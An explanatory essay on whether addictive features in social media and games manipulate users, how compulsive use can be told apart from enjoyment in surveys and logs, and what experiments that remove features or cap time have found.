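A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a packet can tell, without knowing any psychology, that health officials want people to quit. If such a rough understanding is enough for an influence not to be manipulative, most users probably understand feeds well enough, and a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by adding a notice. Bhargava and Velasquez think honesty would help a little. They imagine a café whose coffee becomes more addictive with each purchase, and suggest this might be less bad if the owner told the customers.

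In *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, the legal scholars Esposito and Ferreira argue that informing users cannot solve the problem. The Netflix experiment supports their argument, because the people who kept autoplay could see it working and still watched more than those who switched it off. Another legal scholar, Philipp Hacker, argues that hidden manipulation cannot count as pressure because nobody can be pressured without noticing. Esposito and Ferreira reply that people can notice pressure without understanding it. A shopper who reads that an offer is about to end feels hurried, but may not realise that scarcity is making the product look better.

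Some philosophers don't require manipulation to be secret. They define it as careless influence, which means using whatever works without caring whether it gives people good reasons to act. This definition fits a company that judges its designs only by engagement. It also seems to fit a catchy advertising jingle, so manipulation in this sense need not be very serious.

### Wanting and wanting to want

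Ines's complaint about infinite scroll is that it keeps her doing something she wishes she didn't want to do. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video, while a second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wishing not to want another video. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually produces action. For Frankfurt, people have free will when they can have the will they want.

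Frankfurt's best-known examples are drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates the craving but gives in to it. The willing addict is glad to have the craving and would try to get it back if it faded. A third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. An observer who saw only that all three took the drug could not tell them apart, and a company that looked only at its log data could not tell the same three kinds of user apart either.

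This conflict differs from the economists' self-control problem, in which a person plans one thing and later does another. Ines, by contrast, could be scrolling while wishing she didn't want to. The economists' version is common. In a European Union consumer survey that Sinders and Gad el Rab cite, 31 percent of people said they had spent more time or money than they intended because of features such as autoplay, rewards for continuous use or penalties for inactivity.

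A design can also produce a desire that people then endorse. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that a desire may be someone's own because of its role in their life and its relation to their other desires, even if they did not freely adopt it. On that view, Callum's wish to play every evening can be his own even if the game's makers worked hard to create it.

But Frankfurt was explaining freedom, so his account does not settle whether the company is to blame for Ines's conflict. She could have the same conflict over detective novels, and that would not show that the novelists had wronged her. Her conflict shows that something is wrong with her evenings, but blaming the company also requires evidence of what it did to cause or exploit the conflict.

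### Are addictive features dark patterns?

Esposito and Ferreira classify addictive feeds as "hyper-engaging dark patterns", which they define as interfaces that get people to spend more time on a service by using large amounts of data and some quirk in how people make decisions. They accept that capturing attention is not unfair in itself, and say their definition is neutral about whether the extra time is desirable. But when they argue that the patterns are dark, they add that people spend more time than they *intended*, which is not part of the definition. This matters for Callum because his game could fit the definition without ever keeping him longer than he meant to stay.

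Esposito and Ferreira also argue that such designs are likely to distort the average user's decisions, because everyone's brain responds to dopamine. The evidence they cite on well-being is more mixed. In one review, social media had negative effects on about 10 to 15 percent of adolescents, positive effects on about as many, and little or no effect on most. They acknowledge that lawyers have no agreed way to draw conclusions about the average user from such findings.

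Sinders and Gad el Rab distinguish addictive features from dark patterns. They believe addictive features depend on one another, while a dark pattern can occur alone. For example, a website that makes unsubscribing difficult has a dark pattern even if it protects privacy in every other way.

Facebook's exit process, as Bhargava and Velasquez described it, was a dark pattern whether or not the rest of the site was addictive, because it worked against a decision the user had already made. Users deactivating their accounts saw photographs of five friends, picked by an algorithm, with captions saying that each friend would miss them. If they gave the reason "I spend too much time using Facebook", the site suggested that they receive fewer emails. Permanent deletion began only after 30 days, and logging in during that time cancelled it.

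The claim that addictive features work only in combination is less well supported. Netflix's autoplay increased viewing when researchers changed only that feature, although the rest of the service was still there and extra viewing is not addiction. Maryant Fernández, a former head of digital policy at BEUC, told Sinders and Gad el Rab that she found the boundary between addiction and dark patterns unclear, and warned that regulators would face a very high bar if they had to prove a real addiction. Regulators could judge Facebook's exit page by itself, but they would often have to assess a feed as a whole.

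### Persuasion, pastimes and paternalism

In a discussion published by American Compass, a conservative think tank, one writer compared social media companies to writers, who also want people to keep reading to the next sentence and the next page. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that holding attention is wrong in itself, but a weaker reply to the second premise, because readers can see what a cliffhanger is for.

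Adults may choose pastimes that fill their evenings, and few people would say that chess wrongs a devoted player by being absorbing. The manipulation argument allows for this because it concerns how designers influence people, not how much time people spend.

Another article from the Prindle Institute argues that state control of social media and online games is paternalistic and restricts people's freedom to choose. It treats worries about technology and addiction as a symptom of a deeper difficulty in relating to others. The objection to state control is strongest when a government bans a feature that some users want. Requiring an easy way to close an account takes nothing away from users who want to stay, so the objection has little force there.

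Bhargava and Velasquez suggest, as a compromise, leaving addictive features off unless the user turns them on. Since few people change their settings, most would go without the features, but anyone who wanted them could still have them.

### Choosing designs by their results

On the hidden-influence account, manipulation has to be intentional, which makes the account hard to apply when an A/B test picks the design. Suppose a video app tries sending notifications at ten different times, and its software keeps whichever time brings each user back most often. For Ines, that is 11:30 p.m. Nobody at the company has thought about Ines or about users being tired at that hour, so nobody planned to exploit her tiredness.

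A company that tests designs against each other still chooses the rule for picking the winner. A shopkeeper who tries ten layouts and keeps the most profitable one may not know why it sells more. But if the shopkeeper learns that customers can't find the prices in that layout and keeps it anyway, the shopkeeper can no longer call the result an accident. Similarly, if the company learns that late-night notifications work mainly on tired people who regret opening the app, and keeps sending them, it is choosing to exploit their tiredness.

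A company that can detect a half-percent change in watch time could also ask a sample of users the next morning whether they were glad they had opened the app, so choosing not to find out is a poor excuse. A design that emerged from testing may not have been planned as a trick, but the company is still responsible for the kind of result it keeps selecting.

Outsiders would still struggle to prove what the company knew, so several writers avoid relying on intent. Bhargava and Velasquez take no position on whether companies mean to addict anyone. Esposito and Ferreira argue that the test in European law on unfair commercial practices is a practice's effects, not the trader's state of mind.

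In the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative design to a conflict between users' interests and those of companies that profit from users' time, attention and money. They want companies to prove that their designs do not exploit users. Earlier research they quote recommends shifting the burden of proof only where there is already some sign of an unfair practice. That limit seems sensible, since no company could prove that it had never exploited anyone. A rule that does not require proof of intent is easier to enforce, but breaking it is a different accusation from manipulation, because a company can harm people and owe them a remedy without having manipulated them.

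### The three users and a language streak

Ines has a stronger complaint about the notification than about infinite scroll, which works against her wishes but does so openly. Her complaint about the scroll would be stronger if she had looked for a bedtime setting and the company had buried it in a menu.

Callum has little to complain about so far. He knows his friends expect him at eight, he is glad he wants to join them, and because he pays by subscription, the company has little reason to prolong his evenings. But the company would be manipulating him if its software secretly saved his best rewards for the moments when he seemed about to log off, even though he might never find out and so never regret it.

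Ruth could have a complaint even if the game showed her the odds and the price in dollars. Suppose its software detected that she buys most after failing a level four times, and held back its offers until then. She would know what she was buying, but not why the offer appeared at that moment.

Someone learning Portuguese might use an app that counts consecutive days of practice. The streak relies on people's dislike of losing what they have and brings the company return visits, so the first and third premises hold. But the learner can see how it works and wants the push. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, the learner would try to restore the desire if it faded. If the app dropped the streak, for example, the learner might cross off days on a kitchen calendar. Neither version of the second premise applies, so by this argument the company does nothing wrong.

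The same streak counter could later become a problem. The learner might start opening the app at 11:55 p.m. for the easiest lesson available, learning nothing, because losing the streak now feels worse than not learning Portuguese. If the company noticed this in its data and began selling streak repairs, it would be profiting from a desire the learner no longer endorsed. A free way to pause the count would let the learner decide whether the streak was still useful.

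Snapchat's streaks, which count how many days in a row two people have exchanged pictures, are harder to defend. Bhargava and Velasquez report that teenagers often face immense pressure to keep them going, and a teenager can't stop without ending a friend's streak too.

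## Telling enjoyment from compulsion in surveys and usage data

Someone who opens a language app at 11:55 p.m. because they enjoy Portuguese and someone who opens it only to save a streak can look identical in the company's logs. Both finished a lesson and came back the next day, so both count as successes in engagement metrics. Researchers combine usage data with self-reports to tell such people apart, because neither source is reliable alone.

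### Five possible signals

| Signal | Example of someone it catches | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | Ines, at 21 hours a week | Flags Callum, at 30 hours, and misses Ruth |
| Use late at night | Ines | Flags shift workers and misses people who neglect their jobs by day |
| Frequency of opening | Someone who checks for likes every few minutes | Misses Ines, who opens the app once a night |
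| Failed attempts to cut down | Someone who deletes an app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Tuesday | Misses people who have never tried |
| Regret after a session | Ines, if anyone asks her | Flags people who feel guilty about any idle evening |

The first three signals are easy to get because the company already has the data, but they only show how much and when people use a product.

Failed attempts to cut down come closest to the definition of compulsive use, but a company sees only the attempts people make inside its own product. If someone sets a thirty-minute limit on their phone and overrides it, the phone may record this, while the app's maker sees one long session. If they leave the phone in the kitchen and fetch it at one in the morning, nobody records the attempt. A successful break can also look like a failed attempt to quit, as when a student deactivates an account before exams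 and returns afterwards as planned.

### Facebook's study of its own users

Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, compared several of these signals with users' own accounts of their lives. All three worked at Facebook, so they could link survey answers from 20,505 American users to logs of each person's previous four weeks.

They classed a person's use as problematic if it met two conditions:

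1. The person reported serious harm. Facebook hurt their relationships "very much", cost them sleep very often or always, greatly hurt their work or schooling, or had a very negative impact on their life.
2. The person felt very little or no control over their time on Facebook, or was very or extremely concerned about missing posts.

The researchers required both conditions because someone may stay up late by choice. But worry about missing posts can satisfy the second condition, and it resembles the preoccupation that Charlton and Danforth found among healthy enthusiasts, so a person who felt fully in control could still qualify.

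By this definition, 3.1 percent of American Facebook users had problematic use. Cheng and colleagues call this an upper bound because stricter definitions require more symptoms. But the survey could not include people who had quit Facebook for good, so the share of people who have ever had problems with it could be higher.

The table compares people who reported problems with others of similar age, gender, number of friends and time since joining.

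| Behaviour or opinion | People reporting problems |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | 21.6% more |
| Separate sessions | 13.5% more |
| Messages sent | 62.7% more |
| Share of time in the News Feed | 7.7% lower |
| Share of time on people's profiles | 17.9% higher |
| Deactivated their account in the past four weeks | 2.6 times as likely |
| Rating of how valuable their time on Facebook was | 9.1% higher |

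They also had a larger share of their sessions between midnight and 4 a.m.

All these differences are averages, and the two groups overlap heavily. The gap in time was 0.28 standard deviations. If time in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with problems would have spent longer on Facebook than a randomly chosen person without them 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Time spent is also a weak indicator of problems when comparing men and women. Women in the sample spent 16 percent more time on Facebook than men, but men were 1.4 times as likely to report problems.

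Most people who deactivate Facebook probably don't have a problem with it, because problematic use is rare, even though deactivation looks like a stronger signal. If 3.1 percent of users have problems and they are 2.6 times as likely as other users to deactivate, they make up only about 8 percent of the people who do. People with and without problems also gave Facebook similar reasons for deactivating.

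Cheng and colleagues found that people with problems spent a 7.7 percent smaller share of their Facebook time in the feed, and conclude that this contradicts the image of people trapped in hours of unintentional scrolling. But these people spent 21.6 percent more time on Facebook overall, so they still spent about 12 percent more time in the feed. The study also dates from 2018 and covers a network of friends, so it is weak evidence about the short videos Ines watches.

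The high value ratings are harder to explain. People might have given them to justify the time they had spent. Cheng and colleagues doubt this, because the same people did not rate their interactions on Facebook as more meaningful. That is weak evidence, since people can justify their time online without claiming that their interactions were meaningful. The simpler explanation is that people can value a product and still have trouble controlling their use of it. If so, a company can't rule out compulsion by asking users whether they value its app.

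The study can't show what caused the problems. People who had recently been through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report them, perhaps because they were messaging friends for support, looking up a former partner or sleeping badly. People with problems were also about twice as likely to have seen posts about phone or social media addiction. Such posts may lead people to see their own use as a problem, as in Anderson and Wood's experiment with the word "addictive". Or people who are worried about their use may look for such posts.

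### Why most flagged users would be false alarms

A company might hope to combine such signals into a test that finds users who need help. Suppose it screens 10,000 people, of whom 3 percent have problematic use. The test flags 80 percent of the people with problematic use (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
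| Problematic use | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| No problematic use | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 1,210 flagged users, or about one in five, have a problem. The false alarms outnumber the true cases because far more people don't have a problem than do.

Those accuracy figures are optimistic. If the company used only time spent and still avoided flagging 90 percent of people without problems, the gap in the Facebook study implies that it would flag only about 16 percent of those with problems (again assuming bell curves). About one in twenty flagged users would then actually have a problem.

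How much this matters depends on what the company does to the people it flags. An optional bedtime reminder would barely inconvenience the 970 who don't need it, but locking them out of their accounts would be very unfair. The company could also give everyone it flags a second test. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, 192 true cases and 97 false alarms would remain, so about two in three flags would be correct, but the second test would miss another 48 people with problems. In practice, the errors would probably overlap, because both tests might flag a contented enthusiast like Callum.

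### How well people report their own use

Most researchers outside the companies have had to ask people how much time they spend online. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged use and found a correlation of 0.38, so self-reports account for only about 14 percent of the variation in logged use.

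Groups' average estimates were inaccurate too, falling within 5 percent of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. The rest were evenly split between too high and too low, so researchers can't correct the answers by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25. The questionnaires could be bad, but the correlation would also be weak if time is a poor guide to compulsion. A perfect questionnaire would separate Ines from Callum even though he spends more hours online.

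Inaccurate survey answers can create false links as well as hide real ones. People who feel guilty about their phone use may overestimate their hours and also report more problems. A study that relied on both answers would then find a link between hours and problems, even if logged hours were unrelated to the problems people reported.

The wording of survey questions can also affect estimates of problematic use. Facebook's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) discusses a later internal study that used a deliberately broader definition of the problem. One question asked how often people found it difficult to manage their time on Facebook, which assumes that they sometimes do. Facebook warns that such wording could inflate the estimates, and that people may use Facebook because they can't sleep, rather than lose sleep because they use it. The company had an obvious interest in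 playing down the results, but both points are sound. It also says it was looking for a few behaviours that correlate with problematic use, not building a model to predict it.

### What game makers' logs show

Since 2021, researchers at the University of Oxford and elsewhere have persuaded several game companies to share players' logs. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) used records from Electronic Arts and Nintendo and found that people who played more felt slightly better. This may be because happier people play more, so the next study followed players over time.

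In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues linked six weeks of logs from 38,935 players of seven games to three surveys. They tested whether people who played more than usual in one fortnight felt different in the next. An extra hour a day changed a 13-point measure of mood by an estimated 0.03 points, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.16. The researchers calculated that the average player would need to play about ten extra hours a day to notice a difference.

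Why people played seemed to matter more. Players who enjoyed the game for its own sake later reported higher life satisfaction. Those who felt pressured to play later reported lower well-being on average, although that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, found a similar pattern among Nintendo players, whose well-being was related to how valuable they thought their gaming time was but not to how long they played. This link could partly reflect mood, because a cheerful person may rate both their life and their games more highly.

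These studies are good evidence that an extra hour of play does not harm the typical adult. They are much weaker evidence about compulsive players, because an average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose an extra daily hour lowered mood by two points for 3 percent of players and did nothing to the rest. The average would fall by 0.06 points, a drop that Vuorre and colleagues could not rule out. Compulsive players may also have been missing from the sample. For each game, no more than 3 percent of the people invited took part, and those who dropped out had felt more pressure to play and been less satisfied with their lives.

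In the newest study, *All BANG, little buck*, Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026) tested whether enjoyment brings players back. They surveyed 555 American players every day for a month and collected their logs from Nintendo, Xbox and Steam. Players rated how free, capable and connected to others their latest session had made them feel. On days when this satisfaction was one point higher than usual on a seven-point scale, players were only about one percentage point more likely to play in the next 24 hours, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

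The results were much the same in 101,602 sessions of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning things with a water jet. A player whose satisfaction rose from 1 to 10 on a ten-point scale would be expected to play about six minutes longer and return less than four hours sooner. Players' actual satisfaction typically changed by less than one point.

Perhaps people mostly play when they have a free evening, whether or not they enjoyed the last session. Ballou and colleagues suggest that habit may dominate in the short term, and that satisfaction may take more than a day to affect behavior. Either way, a company that treats each return visit as a sign of satisfaction is probably making a mistake.

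### Can return visits reveal value?

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a more careful way to interpret return visits. "System 2" in the title means much the same as the deliberate self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. They argue that a tempting session may bring someone back soon, but the temptation fades quickly, whereas a session that was worth the time keeps bringing them back for longer.

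Agarwal and colleagues describe a user's visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In simplified notation, the formula is

visit rate = μ + sum over past visits of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

Here μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway, and s is the time since a past visit. The number a₁ is the average number of extra visits prompted by that visit's temptation, and b₁ is how fast this effect fades. The quantities a₂ and b₂ are defined the same way for the visit's lasting value. The model assumes that temptation fades faster than lasting value (b₁ > b₂).

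Suppose a session leads to an average of 0.4 extra visits through each route, with b₁ = 4 per day and b₂ = 1 per day.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day from temptation | Extra visits per day from value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 12 hours | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 day | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | less than 0.01 | 0.05 |

The two routes eventually produce the same number of visits, so we can tell them apart by the timing of visits but not by the total. In the full model, a₁ and a₂ depend on what the person saw. The software fits two profiles to each user's return times, one for what tempts the user and one for what the user values. The company can then rank items using only the profile of what the user values.

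Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this method finds the right profiles if the two effects fade at different rates, the user sees varied content, and what the user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real feeds often break the last condition, for example by saving a friend's big news for someone who has been away for a week.

The researchers tested the method only on artificial data generated from the same model. In these simulations, ranking by estimated value gave users as much value as possible. Ranking by a mixture of value and temptation, which stood in for engagement, gave them only about half as much once the two profiles conflicted even slightly. The method needed a lot of data. One set of simulations used about a million visits by a single user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to make that many visits, so a company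 would have to pool data from people with similar tastes, as the researchers suggest.

The bigger difficulty is that compulsion also brings people back, and not only within hours. The payment experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed that habits can take weeks to fade. The model would count the slow-fading part of a habit as value. If Ines opens the app every night because it is dark and her phone is on its charger, her steady visits could look like those of someone who loves the app. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. When they made both effects fade at the same rate, the estimated profiles were badly wrong.

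The opposite mistake is also possible. The model would class a useful message from a friend as temptation if the message brought someone back within minutes but was irrelevant by the next day.

The researchers expect the method to work better than engagement metrics across many users, even if it misjudges some. That is plausible, and a company could check it by asking people which sessions they were glad they had and comparing their answers with the model's estimates. Without such a check, the method's central assumption that value lasts while temptation passes remains untested.

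### Scoring designs instead of people

Auditing a product's design doesn't require diagnosing anyone. AK EUROPA (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes an audit that the chamber's Vienna branch commissioned. Laura Wiesböck and colleagues at the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna reviewed the research and drew up 55 questions about features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications that create false urgency. They rated the answers on a traffic-light scale. They applied the questions to Instagram and TikTok and found at least 40 features on each that they considered likely to promote addiction.

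Anyone with an account can carry out much of such an audit, and the company can't dismiss the results by claiming that its users are merely enthusiastic. The results also identify things the company could change. Louise Beltzung of the Vienna chamber argued that platforms, unlike nicotine, are not inherently addictive and could keep users through good content instead.

Counting design features does not measure their effects. One autoplay setting might matter more than ten badges, and an audit based on published research repeats that research's mistakes. If auditors had relied on the popular account of near misses, for example, they would have penalised games for a feature with little proven effect on how long people play.

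Auditors could test their questions by scoring many products, including ones that few people regret using. If higher-scoring products also had more users who wanted to cut down, the score would be useful for deciding which companies to investigate. Experiments that remove one feature at a time would still be needed to show which features cause the trouble.

### Who holds the data

The companies hold the most useful evidence, including log data on every user and A/B test results. Outsiders usually get a small part of it, with permission from the company, the user or both. The available records vary considerably even within gaming (Ballou et al., 2026).

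| Platform | How the researchers got the records | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch | Agreement with Nintendo, with players' consent | Time and length of each session, but only for games that Nintendo publishes |
| Xbox | Agreement with Microsoft, with players' consent | Time and length of each session, with codes in place of game titles |
| Steam | A web app the researchers built, with players' consent | Minutes spent on each game in each hour |

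The study's Switch records covered only Nintendo's own games, which accounted for 63 percent of the sample's play on that console. The study had no PlayStation data.

Researchers can now get some data without negotiating for it themselves. Przybylski, Ballou and Foldes (2026) deposited *Open Play*, a collection of game logs and survey answers, with the UK Data Service. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults* (Földes, 2026) uses the collection to study whether late play is associated with worse sleep. The *PowerWash Simulator* data are more detailed. *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* describes records of what 11,080 players did inside the game and their answers to questions that appeared as they played.

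Researchers who study feeds often rely on volunteers who install a tracking app or browser extension, or who request their own records, as in the Netflix experiment. The European Union's Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study certain risks. Volunteers can show researchers what they did and how they felt about it, but not which other versions the company tested or which users stayed up late because of them.

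The game records in the table also leave out spending, so Ruth's $400 a month would not appear in them.

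## What happens when features are removed or time is capped

Logs and surveys can show that heavy users sleep badly, but not whether they would sleep better without the app. Testing this requires taking the app away from some people, or changing it, and comparing them with people who kept it as it was. Researchers have done this by paying volunteers, companies by introducing new settings, and governments by restricting whole age groups' use.

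A restriction can fail to help for three different reasons. Suppose a lock closes Ines's video app after thirty minutes, and a month later she is as tired as ever. She may have kept watching in a web browser, switched to another app, or put the phone away and lain awake because insomnia was causing her tiredness. Researchers can tell these apart if they measure use of both the restricted product and everything else on the screen.

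| Why the problem remains | Use of the restricted product | Total screen time |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Barely falls | Barely falls |
| Substitution | Falls | Barely falls |
| Wrong cause | Falls | Falls |

Only the last row is evidence that the product was not to blame. If people switch to something else, the product may still have been to blame, because the replacement may have the same features.

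### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid 580 Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and compared them with 1,081 who kept it. Deactivation raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Those who deactivated watched more television alone, saw more of friends and family, and knew less about the news. They still used Facebook much less after the payments ended, and put a lower price on it than before.

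*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study from 2020, with parallel experiments on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27 percent were offered $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone was asked to deactivate for a while, both groups knew the study was about quitting, which makes it less likely that one group simply gave the answers it thought the researchers wanted.

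Participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance after they corrected for the 61 outcomes they were testing.

These effects are small. The improvement of 0.060 standard deviations from leaving Facebook would move a person from the middle of the distribution to just above the 52nd percentile. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people answering "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how often they felt happy. The average psychological treatment, such as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook did about a fifth as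 much. This is still a benefit, and it takes none of a therapist's time, but it is far smaller than we would expect if these apps made most of their users miserable.

If all the benefit went to one user in ten, each of them would have gained 0.6 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of therapy. The study offers only limited evidence on whether that happened. People who used the platforms more than the median user did not benefit detectably more than those who used them less. That counts against the simple idea that heavier users benefit more, but half the sample is far too broad a group to isolate people like Ines. The largest effect on Instagram was among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

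Phone records from participants who agreed to tracking show that people who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram used it 20 minutes less, and their total time did not measurably change. Most of them stayed off but switched to other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and a web browser rather than with time offline. The 2018 study had found a larger shift to offline activities, but it relied on self-reported time use.

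Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who most feared losing their accounts presumably did not accept $25 a week to give them up. Participants also left while their friends stayed, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen to people in a collective trap if everyone left at once.

### Why the newer trials disagree

Two meta-analyses from 2025 reach different conclusions. Burnell and colleagues, in *The Effects of Social Media Restriction*, found that cutting down produced a small improvement in well-being. Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten studies of complete abstinence, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or satisfaction with life. In 2024, Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09, which he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch,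 who think social media is harming the young, regrouped Ferguson's studies by the length of the break and argued that breaks of a week or more did help, while very short ones made people feel worse.

The disagreement is small, since one finding is an effect of 0.09 that might be zero and the other is a small effect that probably isn't. Most of the trials were too small to settle it. A simple comparison needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, and about 175 in each group for an effect of 0.3. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), which applies the same method to chatbots, aimed for 625 participants to detect effects of 0.3 or more. A trial of that size would usually miss an effect as small as Facebook's.

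One trial that made substitution difficult did find a large effect. In a 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Noah Castelo and colleagues tested a two-week block on all mobile internet on volunteers' phones. The phones could still call and text, and people could go online at a computer. Daily phone use fell by about half, and mental health and well-being improved on average by around half a standard deviation, even though many participants didn't keep the block on for the full two weeks.

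Deactivation trials may find so little because people just move to another app. The trial that cut off internet access on volunteers' phones found an improvement, but some of it could come from expecting to feel better, since the volunteers had signed up for a break from their phones and knew when they were getting it. The trial also removed everything from maps to work email along with the feeds, so it suggests that phones with constant internet access make some people feel worse, without showing which feature is responsible.

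### Taking the ranking out of the feed

Replacing only one feature of an app is a better test of design. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a reverse-chronological feed for three months during the 2020 election. The others kept the ranked feed.

People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the group with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time than the average American user, while the chronological group spent 37 percent more. Removing the ranking therefore cut time on Facebook by about a fifth.

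Some of the time went to competitors. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that time on TikTok rose 36 percent, or 2.19 hours over the whole study, which is about a minute and a half a day. Time on YouTube rose 20 percent, or 5.63 hours, which is just under four minutes a day. Both apps also have ranked feeds, so someone who lost an algorithmic feed on one platform could still use one on another.

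The drop of a fifth in time spent does not show that people wanted that time back. The experiment's published results concern politics, and three months without ranking did not noticeably change how polarised people were. Many users also find a chronological feed duller, so they may have left because they were bored, not because they had been freed from a compulsion. The feed is still endless, and Ines could scroll through it until three in the morning if she followed enough accounts.

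In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), researchers assigned 58 university students to one of three versions of Facebook on their computers: one without the news feed, one that reminded them what they had come to do, and, for comparison, one that only changed the background to white. Removing the feed and showing reminders both helped students stay on task. But many found the reminders annoying, and some of those without a feed worried about what they were missing. The researchers point out that most people who want to use Facebook less do not want to leave it. A student may want to stop scrolling but still post in a university group, which they couldn't do if they deactivated their account.

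### TikTok's hour and Instagram's teen accounts

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of one hour a day for users under 18. A teenager who reaches it sees a prompt and can enter a passcode to continue. According to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, which NPR reported in October 2024, TikTok had measured the limit's effect beforehand and found that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

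If teenagers who average 108.5 minutes a day are equally likely to stop at any moment, a little over half of them would reach the one-hour prompt on a given day. A fall of 1.5 minutes then means that only about one in forty of those who reached the prompt stopped there. This estimate is rough, but it shows how little the prompt did. It would be odd to say that teenagers who entered the passcode were evading the limit, because TikTok supplied the passcode.

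The same documents describe the tool's main measure of success as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." An executive said the videos urging users to take a break were a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective". TikTok said that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotations. Plaintiffs do choose the most damaging lines they can find, but more context is unlikely to make a minute and a half a large reduction.

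Time limits can reduce use much more than TikTok's did. Adults in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment cut their use by 16 percent with limits they had chosen themselves. TikTok set a one-hour limit for teenagers who had not asked for one, and let them continue immediately. Having to press a button after every episode was enough to shorten Netflix sessions, but TikTok's prompt appears only once, and the feed then continues as before.

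Since September 2024, Instagram has put users under 18 into "Teen Accounts", which mute notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. and remind teenagers to leave the app after an hour of use each day. Meta said in 2025 that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default protections. Users of that age need a parent's permission to loosen them, so some may have kept them to avoid asking. The figure also doesn't measure whether teenagers leave after an hour, since they can keep the reminder on and dismiss it.

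In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the former Facebook engineer Arturo Béjar and a group of researchers and campaigners judged that 30 of the 47 Instagram safety tools they checked were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta disputed the findings. Most of those tools deal with harmful content or contact from strangers, so the report is better evidence of whether Meta keeps its safety promises than of whether time limits work. Muted notifications are the most promising of the time features because they remove a cue to open the app instead of relying on a tired person to decide to stop.

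### Curfews in China and South Korea

In November 2019 China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing at night. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested the effect in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They analysed more than seven billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion accounts, using records from Unity, whose software runs inside many games. They defined heavy play as at least four hours a day, six days a week.

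Heavy play did not fall after the rule. An account was 1.14 times as likely to be used for heavy play in a given week as it had been before, and the researchers had decided in advance that a change this small would not matter.

The study is good evidence that the rule did not reduce heavy play in China as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the children the rule was meant for, because the records did not include players' ages. If minors made up 6 percent of heavy players and every one of them stopped, the total would fall by only 6 percent, and a modest rise among adults would hide it. The study also can't distinguish children who borrowed an adult's identity from children who played games that never checked.

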